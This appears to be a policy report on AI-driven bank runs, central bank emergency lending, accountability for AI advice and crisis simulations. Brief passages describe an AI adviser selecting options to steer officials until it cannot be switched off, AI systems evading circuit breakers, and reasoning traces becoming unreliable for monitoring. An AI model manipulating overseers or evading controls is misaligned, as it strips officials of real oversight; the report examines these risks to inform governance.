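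The first kind of AI used Q-learning, a simple form of trial and error in which a program keeps a running score for each action. The programs played 500,000 rounds. When the fund's return was certain, they coordinated well and all switched from redeeming to staying at about 0.56. When Anand and colleagues added a risk that the fund would default and pay nothing, but kept the average return the same, the programs redeemed far too often, even when the economy was strong enough that staying was always better on average.

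This happened because a default lowered the program's score for staying, so it stayed less often and had fewer chances to learn that staying usually paid well. Redeeming always gave the same safe return. When Anand and colleagues reduced the loss in a default to a quarter of the safe return, the program switched to staying much earlier, though they expect its tendency to redeem to reappear over a long enough period.

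The second kind was the language model DeepSeek R1. Anand and colleagues gave each investor a separate copy, which reasoned about the problem from a written description. Default risk made almost no difference to these investors because they compared average returns. But in the middle range they formed different beliefs about one another, so some redeemed while others stayed. When each received a slightly different private estimate of the economy, their behaviour became much closer to what theory predicts. Their behaviour also depended partly on wording, since they redeemed less when the instructions didn't mention finance.

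A language model can read a central bank's promise to lend and take it into account at once. A trial-and-error program that can't read the promise learns only from what it has experienced, and emergency loans are rare. So even if the central bank announces an automatic lending facility to prevent a run, some AI systems could still join one.

A third simulation, in *Social Contagion and Bank Runs* (Rajan and Ruaño, February 2026), used GPT-4.1 mini to stand in for human depositors, so it isn't evidence about AI depositors. It included 50 depositors each at SVB, First Republic and a safer regional bank. In the main run, depositors withdrew 30 percent of SVB's deposits and 40 percent of First Republic's, and both banks failed. The regional bank lost 6 percent of its deposits and survived.

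Rajan and Ruaño scripted part of the timeline and assumed that news from SVB would affect the regional bank much less than it would affect First Republic, so the order of the failures was partly built in. They also got similar overall results when they replaced the language model with a simple formula. Their stronger finding is that, in 20 simulations of each setting, First Republic failed 5 percent of the time when only information could spread from SVB, and 85 percent when the banks also shared depositors who talked to others in a network. Like the St. Louis Fed's historical comparison, this suggests that connections among depositors deserve at least as much attention as technology.

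None of the three studies compares how quickly humans and AI run on the same bank. Fu and colleagues deliberately set their bank close to a tipping point, and all the depositors in each simulation were copies of one model. In Rajan and Ruaño's model, banks could process withdrawals of at most 10 percent of deposits per round, so the speed of a run depended partly on that limit. The studies give good reason to think AI could cause runs, but little evidence about how many minutes a central bank would have to respond.

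### Four ways to organise the lending

A central bank could keep approving every loan on the day, or it could move some or all of the decision to an earlier date. These ratings are rough judgments, and each arrangement could do better or worse depending on its design:

| Arrangement | Time to lend | Likely error | Moral hazard | Openness to gaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officials approve each loan and value the collateral that day | Hours | Lending too late | Lower, because banks cannot be sure of a loan | Moderate, mainly through false accounts |
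| The bank pledges collateral in advance and officials approve the loan | Under an hour | Relying on old valuations | Moderate, lower with large haircuts | Moderate, because banks choose what to pledge |
| A fixed rule triggers the loan | Seconds to minutes | Lending by mistake or to an insolvent bank | High unless the loan is small and costly | High if anyone can move the indicator |
| AI chooses the intervention | Seconds to minutes | A bad choice in a situation it has not met | High if firms learn to expect rescues | Moderate to high, especially if firms use the same model |

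Banks already commonly pledge loans and securities to the Fed in advance, which lets the Fed value them and set haircuts before the banks need cash. Under Regulation A, which governs the Fed's discount window, a bank in generally sound condition can borrow against this collateral. Officials can still refuse, because the regulation does not oblige the Fed to lend.

The Bank of England's Discount Window Facility is similar. Banks can deliver pools of mortgages and other loans for the Bank of England to assess before any crisis. In January 2025, the Bank of England opened applications for a facility that lends to insurers, pension funds and related investment funds against UK government bonds. These firms sign up and know most of the terms in advance, but the Bank of England decides when to activate the facility.

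Suppose the regional bank had already pledged its $25 billion of business loans, at a 20 percent haircut. Officials could then lend it $20 billion without first valuing the loans or arranging a transfer. A person would still decide whether to lend. If this cut the time from four hours to one, it would save $3 billion at the bank's assumed cost of delay.

Arranging collateral in advance has drawbacks. A haircut that was large enough in spring may be too small by autumn, and a bank can pledge the loans it knows are its worst. Staff therefore have to revalue the collateral regularly and check samples of the loans. The bank also cannot use the pledged loans to borrow elsewhere.

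**A triggered facility** goes further because officials no longer decide on the day whether to lend. For example, a central bank could promise to lend up to $5 billion overnight, against collateral already pledged, to any bank that loses more than 10 percent of its deposits in a day. Central banks already come close to this for the safest assets. In the Fed's standing repo operations, which began in 2021, approved banks and dealers can borrow overnight against government-backed securities on preset terms. They still have to ask, so there is no trigger, but officials do not judge each borrower's solvency that day. Automatic lending is much more controversial when the collateral is a bank's ordinary loans.

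**An AI system that chooses the intervention** could consider more than one indicator. It might recognise that a large withdrawal was a company's tax payment, or help a bank whose problem did not fit the rule. But investors would find it harder to predict whether the system would lend. In the extended model, they might then think a loan less likely, which would reduce the benefit that Danielsson and Uthemann want. The system would also have to choose between objectives in a crisis unlike its training data, when AI wrong-way risk is greatest.

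### How often a trigger would be wrong

Suppose the 10 percent rule covers 100 banks on 250 working days a year, which makes 25,000 checks. A real run hits one of the banks every two years, and the rule catches 90 percent of such runs. On other days it fires by mistake once in 1,000 checks, perhaps because a large customer moved its account.

Each year, the rule would catch an average of 0.45 real runs and raise about 25 false alarms. Fewer than 2 percent of its loans would go to banks with a real run, even though the rule is right on 99.9 percent of ordinary days.

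A second condition would reduce false alarms. Suppose the bank must also have tried and failed to borrow from other banks that day, which is true in only one in 50 false alarms. The rule would then raise one false alarm every two years. If it still caught 80 percent of real runs, about 44 percent of its loans would go to banks facing real runs. But waiting for this evidence takes time, and a payment fault could cause a healthy bank to meet both conditions.

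Whether 25 false alarms a year are acceptable depends on what they cost. If the collateral is government bonds and each mistaken loan costs $5 million, the total is $125 million. The original rule would then be worthwhile if it saved more than about $278 million on each real run it caught. If each hour of delay costs $1 billion, the rule would need to lend only 17 minutes sooner than a committee to save that much.

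Suppose the facility accepts business loans as collateral, and one mistaken loan a year goes to an insolvent bank and loses $500 million more. The rule would then have to save almost $1.4 billion per run, which means lending about 83 minutes sooner than the committee. A committee working with collateral pledged in advance might take less time than that to make the loan. The case for an automatic rule is therefore much stronger when the collateral is government bonds than when it is business loans.

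### Objections to automatic lending

A trigger for automatic lending can encourage the behaviour it is meant to prevent. A fund might push down a bond's price to start emergency lending, and a bank's owners could move their own deposits out to reach the 10 percent mark. Depositors who see a bank approaching the mark might also withdraw their money early if they think the $5 billion will run out.

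Danielsson and Uthemann warn that AI systems may anticipate circuit breakers, which stop trading after a large price move, and avoid them by trading in other markets. A fixed lending trigger has the same weakness, and they do not explain why it would be harder to exploit. A central bank could keep the exact trigger secret, like its lending threshold, but this would make the promise of quick help less certain.

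Automatic lending also leaves no time to judge whether the borrower is solvent. If the regional bank is insolvent, good collateral protects the central bank but leaves the loss with the deposit insurer and the depositors who stay. The central bank could limit the facility to banks that supervisors have recently judged sound, but that judgment may be out of date when the run begins.

Caps and haircuts can limit the public's losses. If the regional bank's business loans are again worth only 56 cents on the dollar, a $5 billion loan with a 20 percent haircut loses $1.5 billion, and one with a 44 percent haircut loses nothing. But one shock could trigger loans to many banks at once. If 20 of them were insolvent, the public would lose $30 billion with the smaller haircut. A cap on total lending would prevent that, but banks and depositors would have a reason to rush for the money before others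 used it up.

Giving an official the power to stop automatic loans offers limited protection. Danielsson and Uthemann argue that people cannot effectively supervise AI that works at machine speed. An official who sees a loan start might have two minutes to decide whether the bank is insolvent, and the evidence on automation bias suggests that the official may accept the system's choice. If depositors learned that an official had stopped a loan, they could also infer that the central bank has doubts about the bank.

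Stopping emergency lending works better between loans than during one, so the central bank could make a first loan automatically and leave the rest to officials. The regional bank needs $20 billion between 2 p.m. and 6 p.m. If withdrawals came at a steady rate, an automatic loan of $5 billion would give officials an hour to decide whether to lend the other $15 billion. Depositors would know that some money was coming immediately, and the central bank would risk only the first $5 billion without a fresh decision.

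Whether this compromise works depends on the speed of the run. If AI agents withdrew the whole $20 billion in ten minutes, the first $5 billion would last two and a half minutes. The central bank would then have to automate much more of the lending, or the authorities would have to slow the withdrawals.

Breeden said in her speech that it was "unlikely to be realistic" to expect a person to approve everything that AI agents do, but this does not settle whether a person should approve emergency loans. She was discussing trading and payments by private agents, where a person cannot check every small transaction. A central bank makes few emergency loans, and each may be worth billions, so it can have people ready to approve them. Breeden also raised the possibility of market-wide circuit breakers and kill switches, which would slow or stop private agents and give officials more time without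 committing public money.

On the present evidence, a central bank should start by getting banks to pledge collateral in advance and by practising how to approve loans within an hour. Where the law allows, it could reasonably add a small automatic loan against government bonds. Letting AI choose the intervention is much harder to justify, because no simulation described here tested an AI lender and the possible losses are far larger.

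### Which disagreements evidence can settle

Several of the disagreements are about facts that central banks can check. They can find out how many depositors let AI agents move their money, and whether banks require confirmation for large transfers. Danielsson and Uthemann say that some banks already use AI extensively to manage their cash, and they recommend that supervisors track this. A central bank can also measure how long its staff take to approve a loan, and run a proposed trigger for a year without letting it release any loans, to count its false alarms.

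It is harder to measure whether private AI systems run sooner when they expect a slow response. Researchers could repeat Fu and colleagues' experiment with a central bank that lends immediately in some simulations and after several rounds in others. They could also tell the depositors about the policy in only half of the simulations, which would show whether the promise itself changes their behavior. Breeden says the Bank of England is working with the Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements on simulations of herding among AI agents.

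Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same figures. Suppose automatic lending would prevent one bank failure every ten years but lose $2 billion of public money on loans to insolvent banks. The rescued bank's uninsured depositors and borrowers would gain, while taxpayers would pay for the losses. One official might accept this to protect jobs, and another might think large depositors should bear the risk of choosing a weak bank.

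The design of the facility also affects who bears the losses. A larger haircut protects taxpayers but leaves the bank less money to repay depositors who are withdrawing. A yearly fee for access would make banks cover some of the losses, including banks that never use the facility. Slowing withdrawals would protect the bank but hurt customers who need their money that day, perhaps to pay wages. An AI system can estimate how much each group would lose, but elected officials should decide how to divide a large loss, and they should do so before the central bank sets the trigger for automatic lending.

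## Giving reasons for the decision and answering for it

Whoever approves the regional bank's loan may have to explain it to a parliament within days, and to an inquiry years later if the money is lost. The law specifies who makes the decision but has far fewer rules about how they reach it. None of the main legal texts for the United States, the euro area and the United Kingdom mentions AI.

### Who decides and who has to justify it

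In the United States, a regional Federal Reserve Bank can lend to a single sound bank through the discount window. Wider emergency programmes, such as the Bank Term Funding Program of 2023, fall under section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act. The version on the Federal Reserve's website requires at least five members of the Board of Governors to vote for such a programme and the Treasury Secretary to approve it in advance. Fewer votes may be enough if the other members are unavailable, according to the Federal Reserve's *Emergency Credit*. The programme must be open to a broad group of borrowers, so the Fed cannot design one to keep a single company out of bankruptcy.

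The act bars insolvent borrowers, but it defines them as firms already in bankruptcy or a similar proceeding, and the Fed may rely on a certificate from the borrower's chief executive. A bank whose assets are worth less than its debts could therefore qualify if no authority has closed it. An AI estimate that the bank is 69 percent likely to be insolvent would not stop the loan by itself, but it would make the loan harder to defend. Within seven days the Board has to send two committees of Congress its justification, the value of the collateral and the expected cost to taxpayers. The act leaves open whether the justification must mention such an estimate.

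In the euro area, the national central bank decides on the loan and bears any loss. The ECB's *Agreement on emergency liquidity assistance* (2024) gives it two business days to report the details, including the haircuts, the reason for the loan and the supervisor's assessment of solvency. Above €500 million, it should inform the ECB beforehand. Above €2 billion, the ECB's Governing Council may intervene, and by a two-thirds vote it can prohibit a loan that would interfere with monetary policy. If waiting would endanger other banks, the national central bank can lend overnight while the Council decides.

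The agreement treats a bank as solvent if its reported capital ratios meet fixed minimums. One is a leverage ratio (roughly capital divided by total assets) of 3 percent. A bank that falls short can still qualify if it has a credible prospect of restoring its capital, normally within 24 weeks of the end of the quarter in which it fell short. Silicon Valley Bank would have passed the leverage test easily on its reported equity, but would have failed if its bonds had been valued at market prices. An AI system that used market values would have contradicted the official test, and the agreement gives no guidance on what to do in that case.

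In the United Kingdom, the Bank of England judges whether a bank is solvent and proposes any emergency loan outside its published facilities. The Treasury (the finance ministry) decides whether to authorise the loan, however small. HM Treasury's *Memorandum of Understanding on financial crisis management* (2025) also describes the Treasury's power to direct the Bank of England to lend when financial stability is seriously threatened, even to a bank that the Bank of England judges insolvent. The Bank of England then acts as the Treasury's agent, and the Treasury covers the Bank of England's losses. Parliament sees the direction and any reply immediately, unless the loan has to stay secret, in which case the chancellor (the finance minister) tells the chairs of two parliamentary committees in confidence.

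The memorandum requires the Bank of England to give the Treasury enough information, early enough, for a fully informed decision. It does not define "fully informed", so the Treasury could receive a solvency figure without learning that a model had produced it.

The ministry's approval is supposed to catch mistakes that the central bank missed. It is unlikely to do so if the ministry only reads the central bank's figure or consults the same vendor's model.

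### Why AI advice is hard to explain

People cannot read a model's workings. Danielsson and Uthemann describe a yes-or-no answer that depends on one configuration of a trillion parameters, the numerical settings a model learns in training. Staff could inspect every parameter and still find nothing that looked like a reason to doubt the regional bank.

The reasons a model gives may also differ from whatever produced its answer. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, describes this text as a useful but imperfect check that may prove fragile. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that visible reasoning is becoming a less dependable guide to what models are doing.

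The third obstacle is that a vendor may refuse to disclose its training data or what it changed in the latest version. Danielsson and Uthemann add that vendors will often be outside the supervisor's country, which would leave the authorities with less control. BIS's *Governance of AI adoption in central banks* (2025), by a task force from central banks in the Americas, also counts dependence on outside suppliers among the main risks. Vendors have some good reasons for secrecy, since a model that everyone understands is easier to manipulate. But a vendor's refusal to disclose is a poor explanation to give a parliamentary committee. When it buys the system, the central bank should therefore negotiate access for a later inquiry, because it will have no time to do so during a run.

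### What an explanation tells a governor

Systems often supply an explanation with their estimate, commonly a feature-attribution score, which divides the estimate among the inputs. Suppose a system starts at 20 percent, the figure for a typical bank that asks for help, and reaches 69 percent for the regional bank because of the day's withdrawals and a fall in the share price. A widely used method, the Shapley value, averages how much each input adds when it is added first and when it is added second.

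Two quite different models can produce the same scores:

| Inputs included | Model that treats the inputs as separate evidence | Model that treats them as overlapping evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 20% | 20% |
| Withdrawals only | 43% | 60% |
| Share price only | 43% | 60% |
| Both | 69% | 69% |
| Score for each input | 24.5 points | 24.5 points |

With separate evidence, withdrawals add 23 points if they come first and 26 if they come second. With overlapping evidence, they add 40 points if they come first and 9 if they come second. The average is 24.5 points in both cases.

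Now staff discover that most of the withdrawals were one company's tax payment, which has no bearing on solvency. The governor might subtract 24.5 from 69, get 44.5 percent and decide to lend because that is below the 50 percent threshold. This is the right decision if the model treats the inputs as separate evidence, because its estimate without the withdrawals is then 43 percent. If the model treats them as overlapping evidence, the estimate is still 60 percent and she should refuse. She can't tell from the scores which kind of model she has, but staff can find out by rerunning the estimate without the withdrawals.

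Attribution scores are still a good guide to what staff should verify first, but they do not show whether an input is true or whether the model is right to treat it as a sign of insolvency.

A written rationale is easier to read but just as easy to misuse. The system might write that the bank is probably insolvent because a third of its loans are to owners of half-empty office buildings. The governor can have examiners check this claim against the loan files, but the rationale does not establish that the office loans produced the figure of 69 percent.

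Staff can test this by changing the share of office loans from a third to a tenth and rerunning the system. If the estimate hardly moves, the office loans may have had little to do with it, or the other evidence may have been enough on its own. Staff can also change something the rationale leaves out, such as the bank's name. If the estimate then drops to 40 percent, the rationale has omitted something important.

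Human advisers also give reasons they thought of after reaching a conclusion, and a governor can still use a good argument wherever it came from. If examiners confirm that the office loans are bad and large enough to wipe out the bank's capital, she can refuse the loan on those grounds and defend the refusal without mentioning the model. If nobody can check the claims in time, she is relying on the model's record in past crises, which is bound to be short. She should say so when she gives her reasons, although a fluent rationale makes it tempting to present the claims as if they had been confirmed.

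### How an adviser can become the decision-maker

Danielsson and Uthemann doubt that limiting AI to advice would leave officials in charge, and argue that the AI would in effect make the decision. As trust in the AI grows, the authority comes to depend on it to find weaknesses and compare responses, though the people who use it may not understand its internal picture of the financial system. In a crisis, the AI presents one option that looks sensible and another that looks disastrous, and officials have no grounds for choosing the second. It may even select the options to produce this result, as human advisers sometimes do. By then, turning it off would be too dangerous because nobody else could do its work.

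Central banks take a different view. *Central banks are confronting the AI dilemma*, published by OMFIF, a think tank for central banks and public investors, describes discussions with ten central banks about managing foreign reserves. These banks were willing to let AI summarise and filter information, but "decisions remain with people". In OMFIF's 2025 survey, 61 percent of central banks said AI did not yet support their operations in any meaningful way, so most of them had hardly tested this principle.

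The principle looks weakest when software filters the options officials see. Mustacchi (2026) argues in *When central banks use AI, who is accountable?* that a system can shape officials' reasoning by influencing which risks and scenarios they consider, even if it has no authority to decide. The paper is about monetary policy, but the argument applies equally to emergency loans. If software reduces ten possible responses to two before the committee chooses, the minutes will still record a human decision.

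Still, officials can depend on an AI system without handing it the decision. A central bank also depends on its payment records, but the records don't decide who gets a loan. How much control officials keep depends on what the system supplies and how close its answer is to the threshold. Suppose reasonable people could put the threshold for the regional bank anywhere between 40 and 70 percent, depending on how they weigh the two possible mistakes. An estimate of 55 percent would leave the decision to officials, while an estimate of 95 percent would lead to a refusal at any threshold in that range and so in practice determine the outcome, unless somebody could challenge it.

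A central bank can find out how much it depends on the AI system by asking how long its staff would need to produce a usable estimate without it. If they need six hours and only four are available, Danielsson and Uthemann are right about that decision. If they need two, the claim that people decide is at least plausible. Good collateral also makes the central bank less dependent on the system, because officials can then lend without settling whether the borrowing bank is solvent.

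### What makes an approval real

Some regulators have begun to doubt that putting a human in the loop is enough. According to Philip Alexander's *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (2026), executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation internationally, suggested that overall accountability matters more. But it would be unfair to hold an official accountable for an emergency loan based on a figure she had no practical way to question. Mustacchi's standard is that people must be able to understand, question and, if necessary, reject what a system produces.

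If the AI's estimate for the regional bank arrives ten minutes before the deadline, the committee can only accept or ignore it. The central bank should set a cutoff for new AI advice, perhaps an hour before the deadline. After that, the committee should see only corrections to facts.

Someone involved in the decision has to know what the system's tests covered and how its error rates change in a crisis, but the governor doesn't need to understand neural networks. For the regional bank, knowing whether the false alarm rate was 10 or 40 percent mattered more than knowing how the model worked.

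A central bank can keep an alternative source of analysis, such as a second system from another vendor or a few examiners who make a rough estimate by hand. Danielsson and Uthemann note that conflicting answers from two systems create problems of their own. A conflict is awkward when time is short, but it shows the committee that the estimate is uncertain. A central bank that has cut its examiners because the model is cheaper has given up the manual estimate, and may not notice the loss until the model fails.

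The committee also needs a way to get options that the system did not offer. The UK memorandum lets the Treasury ask the Bank of England to develop alternatives, and the committee could ask the same of its staff. For the regional bank, the staff might suggest lending $5 billion immediately and deciding on the rest an hour later.

Officials usually have the authority on paper to refuse the system's advice. In practice, requiring them to give reasons for overriding the advice, but not for following it, pushes them towards following it. The central bank should require reasons for both.

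The central bank should also count how often officials reject the system's advice, including in routine work. Suppose the system is wrong 10 percent of the time and officials who check carefully catch half of its errors. They would override it in about 5 percent of cases, and the chance of no overrides in 50 cases would be 0.95^50, or about 8 percent. So 50 approvals in a row would be a reason to look into how carefully officials were checking.

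### Blame and defensive deference

An official may get the blame for overriding advice that proves right, or for following advice that proves wrong. If one of these is much more dangerous for the official's career than the other, that difference can affect the decision.

Suppose the AI system recommends refusing the regional bank, but the head of supervision is 70 percent sure that the bank is solvent. If she overrides the system and is wrong, people will ask why she ignored a warning, and she will receive, say, 10 units of blame. If she follows the system and it is wrong, she can say that she relied on the approved model, and she will receive only 3 units. Her expected blame is 0.3 × 10 = 3 units for overriding and 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 units for following, so following the advice protects her better even though she thinks it is probably wrong.

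In general, if *O* is the blame for wrongly overriding and *F* the blame for wrongly following, overriding is safer for her only when her confidence that the advice is wrong is above *O*/(*O* + *F*). Here that threshold is 10/13, or 77 percent, whereas with equal blame it would be 50 percent. This defensive deference differs from automation bias because she has noticed the problem with the advice and follows it anyway, so more training in spotting errors would not help.

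Officials can also face pressure to reject AI advice. A parliament hostile to AI might punish an official more for "letting a computer decide" than for trusting her own judgment, so she might reject good advice. Whether this pressure is stronger than the pressure to follow the advice will vary by country.

In emergency lending, blame also depends on whether the advice was to lend or to refuse. If a bank fails after the central bank lends to it, everyone can see the loss, but if it fails after being refused a loan, the refusal looks justified. Officials therefore risk less blame by following advice to refuse than advice to lend.

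It can also become unclear who is to blame. An authority can retrain or dismiss a supervisor who makes a mistake, and a court can ask that person to explain a ruling. Danielsson and Uthemann point out that these measures don't work well for AI. A court can examine an authority's guidelines separately from how a human supervisor applied them, but a model combines the guidelines and their application. Its mistakes may also affect every bank it assesses, whereas one supervisor's mistakes affect only a few. Winter, a legal scholar, argues more broadly in *Suspicious Minds* (Winter, 2026) that progress in AI must not come at the expense of people's ability to scrutinise it.

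The central bank can divide the responsibility before a crisis. The head of the team that tested the model should answer for what the tests covered, and the staff who prepared the data should answer for the checks on them. The official who approves the loan answers for using the model's estimate and cannot pass that responsibility on to the vendor.

When the British Treasury uses its power of direction over the Bank of England, it puts its instruction in writing. The Bank can put its objections in writing, and Parliament eventually sees both. This record protects officials who disagree with the instruction. An official who overrides an AI system could have the same protection if she writes down her reasons before anyone knows the outcome. A later inquiry should then judge those reasons by what she knew when she made the decision.

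### A one-page decision record

Mustacchi argues that when AI plays a material role, the institution should be able to reconstruct what the system produced, who reviewed it, what limits they found, whether anyone questioned or overrode it, and who took responsibility for using it. In an emergency, officials need to write this down as they go, because people who know how a story ended tend to remember having expected it. One page is enough. For the regional bank, it might look like this:

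| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Question and deadline | Lend $20 billion? Answer due by 6 p.m. |
| Legal authority | The provision used, who must approve and when each person did |
| Estimates before seeing the AI advice | Head of supervision: 20% chance of insolvency. Other members: 15% to 40% |
| AI advice | 69% with the calm-period false alarm rate, 36% with the crisis rate. Model version and time: 3:10 p.m. |
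| Known limits | No tests on banks with this kind of depositor |
| Input checks | Withdrawals match payment records. Nobody has checked the loan values |
| Other options considered | Lend $5 billion first; take a larger haircut; refuse |
| Decision and terms | Lend $20 billion overnight against $25 billion of business loans |
| Reasons | A run is under way, so the crisis rate applies. At 36%, lending is the less costly risk |
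| Disagreement | One member would refuse until examiners have seen the largest loans |
| What would change the decision | Evidence that the bank's loans and bonds are worth less than 80 cents on the dollar |
| Person responsible | The governor, by name, at 4:40 p.m. |

A secretary can fill in this page during the meeting, so it need not delay the loan. The software should automatically save the exact inputs, instructions and output, because the central bank might otherwise be unable to reproduce the estimate. A vendor may replace the model within weeks, and a language model may answer the same question differently the next day. The page also contains much of what the Fed would have to send Congress within seven days under section 13(3), or what a euro area central bank would have to send the ECB within two days.

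Suppose the bank fails a month later and the central bank loses $6 billion. An inquiry can see from the record that officials put the chance of insolvency at 36 percent. If either mistake would cost $10 billion, lending had an expected cost of $3.6 billion and refusing $6.4 billion, so lending could be the right decision even though it lost money. Without the record, the loss may look like proof of bad judgment.

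The inquiry can then look for any mistake. If the loan values were false, the fault would lie with the bank and with the failure to check them. If the actual false alarm rate was close to 10 percent, the testing team had misjudged the model. If the loan values and the testing were both sound, investigators might still question whether the two kinds of mistake were equally harmful. The officials who set the threshold made that policy judgment. Comparing members' first estimates with their final ones would show how far the AI advice moved them.

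The Fed's review of Silicon Valley Bank tried to establish how surveillance reports had influenced supervisors, but it lacked a record of how supervisors had used them. Unless investigators know whether anyone used a warning, they cannot determine whether the authority needs better warnings or people who act on them.

Even a complete record can't show what would have happened if the central bank had refused to lend, and officials who expect an inquiry may write reasons that are tidier than their real ones. Investigators should compare the written reasons with the saved inputs and with the accounts of members who disagreed.

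The record also has to stay secret while the bank is open, because a leak could restart the run. A central bank could follow the British practice for secret loans by showing the record to a few committee chairs in confidence and publishing it once the danger has passed.

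## Rehearsing with AI advice in crisis simulations

Even with a tested AI system, an agreed lending threshold and a one-page decision record, a central bank may not know how its officials will use them when a bank is about to run out of cash. Real runs are too rare to learn this from, so the usual substitute is a crisis simulation exercise, in which officials respond to timed messages, called injects, about an invented crisis.

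### How an exercise works

The World Bank had run 39 crisis simulation exercises by the end of 2020, mostly for one country at a time. Lee (2023), in *The World Bank Crisis Simulation Exercise Handbook*, distinguishes them from simpler kinds of practice. In a drill, people carry out steps they already know. In a table-top exercise, everyone hears the same facts and discusses what they would do. In the World Bank's role-playing exercises, each team receives only what it would know in a real crisis and has to act on it.

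The organisers form a control team, and the officials form player teams, one for each authority. The control team writes the storyline in advance. On the day, it sends private emails and public news, and plays everyone who isn't in the room, such as the troubled bank's chief executive or a journalist. For example, the supervisor might learn that many of a bank's office loans are in default, while the central bank learns that the same bank wants to borrow $20 billion. Neither can judge the request well until they share what they know.

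Toronto Centre's *Designing and Implementing a Systemic Financial Crisis Management Simulation* (2020) describes four steps for preparing a simulation. The simulation's writers first outline the scenario, then work out the sequence of events and the authorities' probable responses. Next they write the messages and the balance sheets of the fictional banks. Finally they decide who receives what, and they may write spare messages in case a team acts unexpectedly. The scenario usually moves from the failure of a few small banks to a wider crisis, then to the rescue or closure of a large bank, and ends with the market's reaction. Toronto Centre, which trains financial supervisors and has run more than 100 simulations, wants the governor or a deputy to take part in person. Afterwards the participants review what happened together.

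These exercises run faster than real crises. Toronto Centre fits a week of events into six to eight hours, roughly 24 times real speed. At that speed, the regional bank's four hours would last ten minutes. That may be fine for practising who calls whom, but it would distort any finding about AI advice, because people cannot read a loan file or question an estimate 24 times faster than usual. A rehearsal of one lending decision should therefore take a whole afternoon.

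The two guides differ on whether an exercise is a test. Toronto Centre describes its tailored simulations as targeted stress tests of a country's preparedness, while Lee avoids the word "test" and prefers "game". In the World Bank's experience, officials who think they are being graded give textbook answers, or put off decisions while they ask for more information. In one exercise, the participants thought they were there to test their new crisis manual and checked each new development in the scenario against it, and the exercise became the longest the World Bank had run.

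Lee's warning applies to AI advice. An official who feels watched might reject the system's estimate to look independent, or follow it to look modern. So it makes sense to score committees in groups and promise participants that nobody will see their individual results.

### What authorities rehearse now

On 18 April 2026, the FDIC hosted a joint exercise in Washington for the heads of the main financial authorities of the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Banking Union, which covers the euro area (FDIC 2026). The US participants included the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and two market regulators. The UK Treasury and the Bank of England also took part, as did the European Central Bank, the European Commission and the Single Resolution Board, which handles failing banks in the banking union.

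The purpose was to practise closing or restructuring a very large international bank in an orderly way. The Single Resolution Board (2026) called it part of a regular series, which began in 2014 (Single Resolution Board, 2022). No AI adviser is known to have taken part, and neither of the 2026 statements mentions one.

A parliamentary committee called for stress tests of AI-driven market shocks. In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Breeden (2026) agreed that such tests were valuable and said the Bank of England was working AI scenarios into its cyber and operational tests.

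| Exercise | Timing | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber and operational stress test, 2026 | Under way, findings due in summer 2027 | How firms cope with disruption at a cloud provider and other suppliers |
| Industry-wide simulation | October 2026 | Disruption at a global cloud provider |
| Exercise for authorities | December 2026 | How authorities coordinate when several incidents involving frontier AI happen at once |
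| Cyber and operational stress test, 2027 | 2027 | How firms and the wider sector respond to disruption involving frontier AI and restore services |
| Next system-wide scenario | Undecided | Possibly market turmoil caused by AI |

Frontier AI here means the most capable models. The Bank of England's *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)* gives the details of the 2026 stress test, and Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) gives those of the next three exercises. Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that the last of these is only one of several options under discussion. The current system-wide exercise, on private markets, already includes a fall in the value of AI companies.

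In these exercises, the trouble comes from AI or from a failing supplier such as a cloud provider. A cloud failure could also cut officials off from their own AI system during a run. None of the announcements mentions rehearsing for that, or rehearsing with AI advice at all.

### Writing the scenario, playing a role and advising

AI could enter an exercise in three ways, and good results in one say little about the others.

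A language model could **write the scenario**. Breeden has suggested that AI agents could generate scenarios for how current conditions might go wrong, perhaps using a "digital twin", a detailed computer copy of the financial system. There is some evidence on how well AI writes realistic background material. In *FOMC In Silico* (Kazinnik and Sinclair, 2026), a language model searched the web and wrote its own version of the Beige Book, the Federal Reserve's regular report on regional business conditions. In July 2025, its growth ratings closely matched the official ones in 8 of the 12 Federal Reserve districts and differed widely in the other 4.

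Some of that difference may reflect newer information. But the printed sample for the Dallas district includes a steel plant in Ascension Parish, which is in southern Louisiana and belongs to the Atlanta district. A similar error in an inject could send a team to the wrong supervisor, so staff need to check AI-written messages before the exercise.

AI could also **play a role**, such as a depositor, a bank or an official. Examples include the experiments with simulated depositors and Project Logos, the Bank of England's joint work on herding among AI agents. In an exercise, AI players could answer dozens of calls at once, which a small control team can't do.

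The third use is to **advise the participants**. No central bank appears to have published the results of a crisis exercise in which officials received AI advice.

A central bank that uses AI both to play roles in a simulation and to advise the participants should use a different model for each purpose. If copies of the same model play the regional bank's chief executive and advise the committee, the adviser may predict the chief executive's behavior far better than it would predict a real person's. The adviser also must not have access to the storyline.

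### Simulated Federal Reserve meetings

The most thorough attempt to have AI play officials is Kazinnik and Sinclair's simulation of the Federal Open Market Committee, whose voting members, up to 12 of them, set the main US interest rate. They had a separate copy of GPT-4o play each member, using a description based on the real person's career and views.

Each simulated meeting goes through the following steps:

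1. Every member receives the economic data available at the time and privately recommends a rate.
2. The members discuss the economy without naming a rate. The junior members speak first.
3. Each member states a preferred rate, having heard the discussion.
4. The chair proposes one rate, and may revise it if enough members object.
5. The members vote. If a majority dissents, the committee adopts the median of their preferred rates.

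Kazinnik and Sinclair ran this simulation for 218 meetings between February 2000 and June 2026. The simulated rate was off by an average of 8.3 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), compared with 12.6 for assuming no change. In the 74 meetings where the Federal Reserve changed the rate, the simulation was off by an average of 12.8 basis points, compared with 37.0 for assuming no change, and it got the direction right 92 percent of the time.

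These figures concern the committee's decision. They do not show that the simulation can predict individual members' votes, because Kazinnik and Sinclair set the threshold for dissent to roughly match its historical frequency. They also reset the simulation to the actual interest rate before every meeting, so errors could not build up.

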